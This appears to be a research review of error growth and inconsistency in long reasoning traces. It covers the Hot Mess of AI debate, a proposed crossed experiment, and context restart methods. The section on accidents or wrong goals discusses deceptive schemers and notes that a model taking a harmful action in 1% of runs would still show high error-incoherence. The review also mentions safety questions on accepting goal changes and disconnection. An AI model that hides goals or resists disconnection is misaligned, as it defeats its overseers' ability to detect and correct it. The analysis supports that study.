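| Self-conditioning or lock-in | Scatter if each run starts from a different chance mistake |
| Attention dilution | Scatter if the model guesses at what it lost; agree if the loss always favours the same wrong answer |
| Training that favours length | No direct prediction |
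| A distractor that always misleads | Agree |

Compounding and lock-in predict the same scatter, so scatter can't distinguish them. They differ within a run, because continuations from the same mistaken prefix should agree if the model has locked in. Feng and colleagues continued traces eight times from several points and found that the answers, right or wrong, agreed more when the continuations started later. That fits lock-in, but the answers could also agree because little is left to change late in any trace.

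Wrong answers that vary across samples can also come from a systematic weakness. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, although every failure has the same cause. Conversely, random slips can produce the same wrong answer if one kind of slip is especially common. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) followed sixteen models' answers as their reasoning progressed and found that traces with similar uncertainty could reach their answers in different ways.

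Agreement is more useful for ruling explanations out. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned sequences of tool calls, and a vote selected the most common plan among repeated samples. When the plan selected for Qwen3.5-9B was wrong, an independent run selected the same plan in 24 of 25 cases. Independent random errors would rarely produce this agreement unless one error were far more likely than the others.

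### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main evidence on how this pattern changes with length comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on several kinds of task:

- **Multiple choice:** GPQA and MMLU, a broader test of academic and professional subjects.
- **Programming:** SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real software and checks the result with automated tests.
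- **Safety questions:** a set that asks models about matters such as accepting changes to their goals or being disconnected.

Each question had at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts with different worked examples, sampled three times each, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt. The main results on the leading models used the probabilities the models gave each option, with error split into random and systematic parts using cross-entropy instead of squared distance. The squared-distance version showed the same trend.

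On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Both bias and variance were larger on questions that led to long reasoning, but variance grew faster. The models were also less accurate on these questions, so this comparison can't show whether their errors became less consistent because the reasoning was long or because the questions were hard.

Hägele and colleagues removed much of that ambiguity with a small synthetic experiment. They trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. At each step the network received only its current position, so its input never grew and contained no earlier text. Attention dilution therefore can't explain the rise, but an accumulation of small errors can. However, the networks always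 chose their most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points.

### Long and short attempts at the same question

To control for difficulty, the researchers split each GPQA question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was about the same in both halves. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

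The study's most useful result is that the model's errors are less consistent when it happens to reason for longer than usual. Accuracy barely changed, so this doesn't show that the model does worse. For single-choice answers, higher error-incoherence at the same average accuracy means that the errors are spread over more questions or that the wrong answers match less often.

Causation could also run the other way, since a model may write more on runs where it is unsure. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of how models' values influence their numerical estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less biased estimates on 8 of 9 questions. But the first estimate in the trace seemed to affect both the length of the reasoning and the final bias, so the correlation was not evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias.

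Raising the reasoning budget is a better test of whether length itself makes errors less consistent, because the researcher decides which runs get more. If it did, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. On GPQA, they improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction, but they could not see how the commercial models implement budgets. When they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", they found no clear relation with error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU.

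Forcing a model past its natural stopping point gives a different result. Althoubi reports that Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found this made answers more varied and less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues extended the reasoning by inserting "Wait", so the damage may come from interrupting a finished argument. A bigger budget leaves the use of the extra tokens up to the model.

Averaging several attempts, called ensembling, also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model in the last row of the first table, averaging ten attempts would cut error-incoherence from 73% to 22%. This reduction follows mathematically whatever caused the variance, so it shows which errors repetition can remove but doesn't help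 identify the mechanism.

### When reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Althoubi found what looks like the opposite result when comparing Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes in the same 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, with eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. Wrong answers matched more often in thinking mode in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model's collision index was 51% with thinking and 38% without. On GPQA, the larger model's was 74% with thinking and 61% without.

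Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes had failed at least twice, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

The two studies are compatible. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short. They also measured different things. If reasoning cuts the error rate on a question from 40% to 10% and raises the chance that two wrong answers match from 60% to 75%, then by the formula above, error-incoherence rises from 68% to 91%, even though wrong answers match more often.

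### Other explanations for the scatter

According to a post on the forum LessWrong, the within-question comparison controls for each question's overall difficulty, but the result could have another explanation. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long chain can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model was answering it.

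The within-question result can't rule out this explanation, which would produce the same pattern. The other evidence counts against a simple version of it. If it were right, larger budgets should have opened up more options and raised error-incoherence, but they mostly lowered it slightly. In Althoubi's data, wrong answers to multiple-choice questions clustered more when the model reasoned. The explanation could still hold if the longer traces also contained more checking, which would eliminate some of the extra options.

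Hägele and colleagues don't answer this objection, and they state that their experiments did not investigate the mechanism. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, called the relationship between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust" in a reply to a different critic. The relationship appears on every task, but a robust correlation can still have a cause other than length.

Another LessWrong post predicts that decaying attention is the main cause. It divides incoherent failures into three kinds: the model loses track of information it had, never looks for information it needed, or weighs its values wrongly. The post argues that only the first should become more common as the context grows. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and checking whether the failure disappears.

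The prediction fits the greater inconsistency of long attempts but is hard to reconcile with their accuracy. If the model were losing information it needed, long attempts should also be wrong more often, and larger budgets should have made the problem worse. Error-incoherence also rose in the synthetic experiment, where the networks had no earlier text to attend to. Attention may still matter in long programming tasks, where an instruction can be thousands of tokens back. The proposed test resembles Lei and colleagues' replays of earlier conclusions, which brought only small gains on mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

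### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues suggest that if errors on long tasks come mainly from variance, future failures of more capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI trying to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They build on Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue badly chosen goals their developers trained into them, and think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

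RobertM, a LessWrong writer, rejects this inference in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be very high even when the errors are tiny. RobertM sees no reason such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal, and objects that readers will take "incoherence" in its everyday sense. RobertM does not dispute the finding about length, and thinks the paper could have honestly reported it.

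The authors accepted some of this criticism. In a comment on RobertM's post, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the accompanying blog post sloppy, apologised for the post and revised it.

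He still defends the inference. He argues that if variance dominates a model's errors, any wrong goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same from one run to the next. A deceptive schemer, meaning a model that hides a goal of its own, would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would show up as bias.

That holds only if the schemer acts in a large share of runs. By the formula above, a model that gives the same wrong answer in 1% of runs and the right answer in the rest has an error-incoherence of 99%. A model that took the same harmful action in 1% of its runs would get the same score. So RobertM is right that high error-incoherence is little reassurance about a model's goals.

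The evidence on model size is also weak. Sohl-Dickstein points out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings: a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence, and the experiment with tiny networks. In the third, which tested real language models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and usually somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest.

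The within-question result doesn't support the inference either. If a model picks option C on one run and D on the next, that isn't evidence about its goals, because a science question gives it no goal to pursue. The safety questions are more relevant. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample, but it was only describing what it would do, and the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

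## Separating the explanations in one experiment

Long traces usually contain more mistakes and more competing tokens than short ones, and they often come from harder problems. *FoE* (2026) describes the mistakes in a trace as a forest in which each tree starts with a wrong value or assumption and grows wherever the model reuses it. New trees can start at any point, so mistakes multiply as the trace grows. Because these factors tend to increase together, an investigator who tests one explanation and finds an effect may be measuring the effect of a different factor.

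*The Deterministic Horizon* reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error, but differences between puzzles could produce this whole gap without any error causing another. The same two figures would result if the models had a constant 8.9% error rate on 37% of the puzzles and never erred on the rest. An error rate that rises with each step explains little of the gap. Over 50 steps, the rising rate the paper uses for GPT-4o would make errors only about 1.1 times as likely after an error as after a correct step, while the measured ratio is 2.9.

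### Crossing length with mistakes

A crossed design varies length and mistakes separately. For each problem, a program writes a short history and a long one, each in a version with mistakes and a version without. The short histories might have 20 steps and the long ones 400. All four versions lead up to the same target step, which needs a result from the start of the history. The other steps are separate calculations of equal difficulty. In the versions with mistakes, the program changes the digits in one result out of ten, but never in a result that the target step uses. The model then completes the target step several times from each history. Because every problem appears in all four versions, the long histories don't have harder problems than the short ones.

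Changing one result in ten puts 2 mistakes in the short history and 40 in the long one, so the share of mistakes is the same but the number is not. Either could matter, and a fifth history that is long but has only 2 mistakes would help show which one does.

The explanations predict the following accuracies at the target step.

| Explanation | Short, clean | Long, clean | Short, with mistakes | Long, with mistakes |
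| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection effect | Baseline | Same | Same | Same |
| Compounding errors at a constant rate | Baseline | Same | Same | Same |
| Self-conditioning | Baseline | Same | Lower | Lower by the same amount |
| Attention dilution | Baseline | Lower | Same | Lower by the same amount |
| Self-conditioning and dilution, acting separately | Baseline | Lower | Lower | Lower by the sum of the two |
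| Self-conditioning and dilution, reinforcing each other | Baseline | Same or lower | Same or lower | Lower by more than the sum |
| Training that favours length | Baseline | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

This experiment can't test the explanation that training favours length, because the program sets the length. If accuracy is the same in all four cells, neither length nor earlier mistakes make a step less reliable, and errors compounding at a constant rate are then the natural explanation for any real decline.

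Suppose the model gets the target step right 99% of the time after a short clean history, 97% after a long clean one and 90% after a long one with mistakes (these numbers are invented). Length then accounts for 2 points of the loss and earlier mistakes for 7. Whether that division holds in general depends on the model's accuracy in the remaining condition, a short history with mistakes. The table shows two possible results for that condition.

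| | Clean | With mistakes | Cost of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 99% | 92% or 98% | 7 or 1 points |
| Long | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Cost of length | 2 points | 2 or 8 points | |

At 92%, mistakes lower accuracy by 7 points at either length, so the effects of length and mistakes add up. At 98%, mistakes lower it by 1 point in a short context and 7 in a long one. This 6-point difference is an interaction, so the loss can't be divided cleanly into a part due to length and a part due to mistakes. An investigator who tested mistakes only in short contexts would have found a 1-point effect and probably dismissed self-conditioning.

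Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. In the long history, mistakes raise the error rate from 3% to 10%, a factor of 3.3. The same factor in the short history would raise it from 1% to 3.3%, for an accuracy of 96.7%. Mistakes would then add 7 percentage points in the long history and 2.3 in the short one, which is an interaction in points but not in ratios. The investigator should choose the scale before collecting data and plan for a large sample. Detecting the 2-point effect of length with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 770 trials per cell, while detecting a 2-point interaction takes roughly 3,600.

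Sinha and colleagues' main test with doctored histories covered three of the four cells: the first turn, turn 100 with a clean history, and turn 100 with a history containing mistakes.

### Three skills in the same run

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) separates skills that most experiments score together, though it doesn't vary length and mistakes independently. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in its context.

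The study scored the counter, local processing (the code and the sum) and duplicate recognition separately. It also tested the effect of adding text before every record: the rules of the task, a list of the codes seen so far, or irrelevant prose with made-up codes. These results come from one of two machines, with 20 runs per condition except where noted.

| | No extra text | Rules (8 runs) | Codes seen so far | Irrelevant text |
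| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with a counter error | 0 of 20 | 6 of 8 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Local processing errors per step | 0.77% | 0.69% | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| Chance per step of a first duplicate-recognition error | 0.39% | 14% | 0.19% | 0.48% |

Extra text disrupted the counter but had no clear effect on local processing. Total context length can't explain the counter's failures, because each block of text disappeared from the history after its own step. At step 100, the context was only about 14% longer with the irrelevant text than without it. The counter stayed correct for all 400 steps with no extra text, but typically failed at around step 18 with the list of codes, when the context was still short. The list also disrupted the counter more than the irrelevant text did, despite being shorter. A list of made-up codes in the same format caused failures about as early and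 as often as the real list, so relevance does not seem to matter.

With no extra text, only duplicate recognition clearly got worse over time. The chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model got no worse at spotting repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Most of its late errors were either missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which cannot occur early in a run, or false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. Simple decay with distance fits poorly, because the model missed 25% of the repeats at 150 steps and only 10% at 300. Confusion among a growing number of similar codes fits the false alarms better.

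To check whether earlier mistakes caused the rise, the study looked only at steps before a run's first error of any kind. Duplicate-recognition errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 early steps to 5 in 385 late steps on one machine, with a similar rise on the other. This comparison of short and long error-free histories suggests that duplicate recognition declines even without earlier mistakes. But it includes only five late errors per machine, and the late steps include the harder long-distance repeats.

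The researcher then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. This is an inherited error rather than self-conditioning, because each later reply correctly added one to the number before it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

The reminder also prevented the counter errors that occurred with the irrelevant text. Across 200 steps, 15 of 20 runs made a counter error with the irrelevant text alone, 19 did when it was followed by neutral text of the same length as the reminder, and none did when it was followed by the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 relapsed. A program with access to the true count supplied the reminders, whereas in Lei and colleagues'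 replays the model had to list its own conclusions, which could be wrong.

The study's counter stayed stable, while Sinha and colleagues' running total failed. The study attributes this difference to its easier steps, since the model could add one each time just by continuing a visible pattern. Its finding that extra text can harm almost only one skill adds to Du and colleagues' work on long inputs. These results come from one artificial task and one family of models with reasoning switched off, so they may not carry over to reasoning traces.

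The study's scoring had to be corrected because it first gave each reply a single error label, so a counter error hid any error in the sum. With the list of codes, this concealed 38 of 43 local processing errors on one machine and made the list appear to improve arithmetic. Giving each step of a trace a single label risks the same mistake.

### Restarting from a short context

If long contexts cause drift, replacing them with short ones should reduce it. Developers also have a practical reason to try this, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the context's length.

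Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced a method called Delethink:

1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. A program deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000.
3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program deletes again.
4. The process stops when the model answers or has written 24,000 tokens in total.

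A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with reinforcement learning did at least as well on competition mathematics as the same model trained on unbroken traces of up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model kept improving when given up to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the other levelled off near its training limit.

Larger models could work this way without special training. With 16,000-token contexts, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 GPQA questions by majority vote, compared with 159 in unbroken traces. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 138 either way. Both models did worse than usual on large crosswords, where they needed words they had found much earlier.

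*InftyThink* (2025) carries a summary forward instead of the most recent text. The researchers cut existing traces into segments, had another model summarise each one, and trained a model to reason in this format. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning so the model could also learn when to summarise and what to keep. In each round, the model receives only the question and its latest summary. The table gives average accuracy and tokens written on MATH-500, two years of AIME and GPQA.

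| Model | Unbroken trace | Summarise and restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 41.7%, 12,100 tokens | 44.1%, 14,200 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, after | 47.3%, 14,500 tokens | 54.0%, 20,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before reinforcement learning | 53.8%, 10,600 tokens | 53.7%, 11,400 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, after | 57.1%, 13,600 tokens | 58.7%, 15,700 tokens |

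The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the smaller model scored 50.9% with restarts and 38.8% without them after reinforcement learning. The restarting model had an advantage, because it could use ten rounds of 8,000 tokens while unbroken traces had to stop at 32,000. But extra text can't explain the whole gain. When Yan and colleagues also rewarded the smaller model for finishing in fewer rounds, it averaged 50.6% with 10,700 tokens, so its traces were both more accurate and shorter than the unbroken ones. The larger model gained much less from restarts.

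### A restart that keeps a mistake

Restarting from a good summary replaces a long context containing mistakes with a short one without them. In the invented example, this would raise accuracy from 90% to 99% whether length or mistakes had caused most of the drop in accuracy. Attention dilution and self-conditioning both predict this improvement, so a restart can't distinguish between them. Feng and colleagues' removal of failed attempts has the same limitation.

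The gain could also have a cause other than these two mechanisms. Aghajohari and colleagues applied Delethink at test time to the model they had trained on unbroken traces. Its accuracy rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. This improvement disappeared when they let the context grow to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that a model with fewer than 8,000 tokens in its context behaves as though it has plenty of budget left, so it keeps working on the problem.

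A more informative experiment would restart the model from two summaries of equal length. They would be identical except that one keeps a mistake from the trace, in a result the remaining work doesn't need. If the model does equally well from both, and better than it did in the long trace, the shorter context explains the improvement. If accuracy stays as low as before with the summary that contains the mistake, the mistake explains the low accuracy. The opposite test keeps the full trace and corrects its mistakes in place.

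Every version needs the same number of remaining tokens, to rule out the budget effect. The share of wrong lines should also match that of the original trace, since one mistake makes up a much larger share of a ten-line summary than of a thousand-line trace. The same writer should produce both summaries. When Yan and colleagues gave the smaller model another model's summaries in place of its own, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning and fell by 2.5 points after it.

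The closest existing evidence suggests that a mistake would still do harm in a short context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong draft solutions made models more likely to make errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt marked the drafts as wrong. Neither fine-tuning nor cleaning up the context fully restored the accuracy models had without the drafts. But a wrong solution to the same problem also gives the model a flawed method to copy, so these results don't establish whether an unrelated mistake makes new ones more likely.

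Summaries can also introduce problems. *IterSynth* (2026) describes a system that searches the web and keeps a running summary of its findings. In some failures, the summary included incorrect information from a source, and the system misread correct evidence it found later. In others, the summary recorded two facts but omitted the connection between them. The paper presents these as examples and doesn't report how common they are.

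### Whether long reasoning needs restarts

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that restarts, or something like them, are necessary. The argument concerns the "decision advantage", which measures how well the model's internal state distinguishes the right conclusion from the wrong one. It is 1 when the state settles the question and 0 when the state is no better than chance. Liao assumes that every step multiplies this advantage by at most η, a number below 1. After L steps, an initial advantage of ρ₀ has then shrunk to at most

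ρ₀ × η^L

If reliable reasoning requires an advantage of at least τ, the longest reliable chain is

L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η)

With ρ₀ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, L* is about 2,200 steps if η is 0.999 and about 22,000 if η is 0.9999. The limit therefore depends almost entirely on η, which Liao proposes a way to estimate but does not measure in any language model.

The mathematics is correct, but the exponential decay follows directly from the assumption that every step destroys a fixed fraction of the useful information. Liao acknowledges that the paper assumes this loss and does not derive it. The assumption is doubtful for an ordinary trace, because the model adds text without erasing any, so the full context still contains all the earlier information. That information may become harder for the network to use, but this is the attention dilution hypothesis, which needs its own evidence. The theorem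 also excludes backtracking, which reasoning models do routinely.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem does not show that dividing the reasoning into segments helps. Twenty segments of 100 steps shrink the advantage by a factor of (η^100)^20, the same as η^2000 for one unbroken chain. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text and question it came from. A restart would help only if something, such as an outside check, restored the lost information at each break.

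Liao's experiments don't fill this gap. One uses a synthetic task in which an agent must guess an exact sequence of actions without feedback, so its chance of success falls exponentially by construction. Another simulates a walk along a line with random backward steps, but Liao reports no figures for it.

The only test with real language models used Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in TextWorld, a text-based game in which the player moves between rooms. Agents with periodic resets explored more rooms and backtracked less. But the experiment stored each model's output and reused it whenever the same room and choices came up, so an agent without resets would repeat its earlier choice and get stuck in a loop, even with a short history. The agents with resets also had a rule that removed repeated moves, which could break those loops without any reset.

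Delethink's results also suggest that restarts aren't strictly necessary. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had nearly the same accuracy with shorter contexts as with unbroken traces. If the unbroken traces had passed a critical length, shorter contexts should have made the model clearly more accurate.
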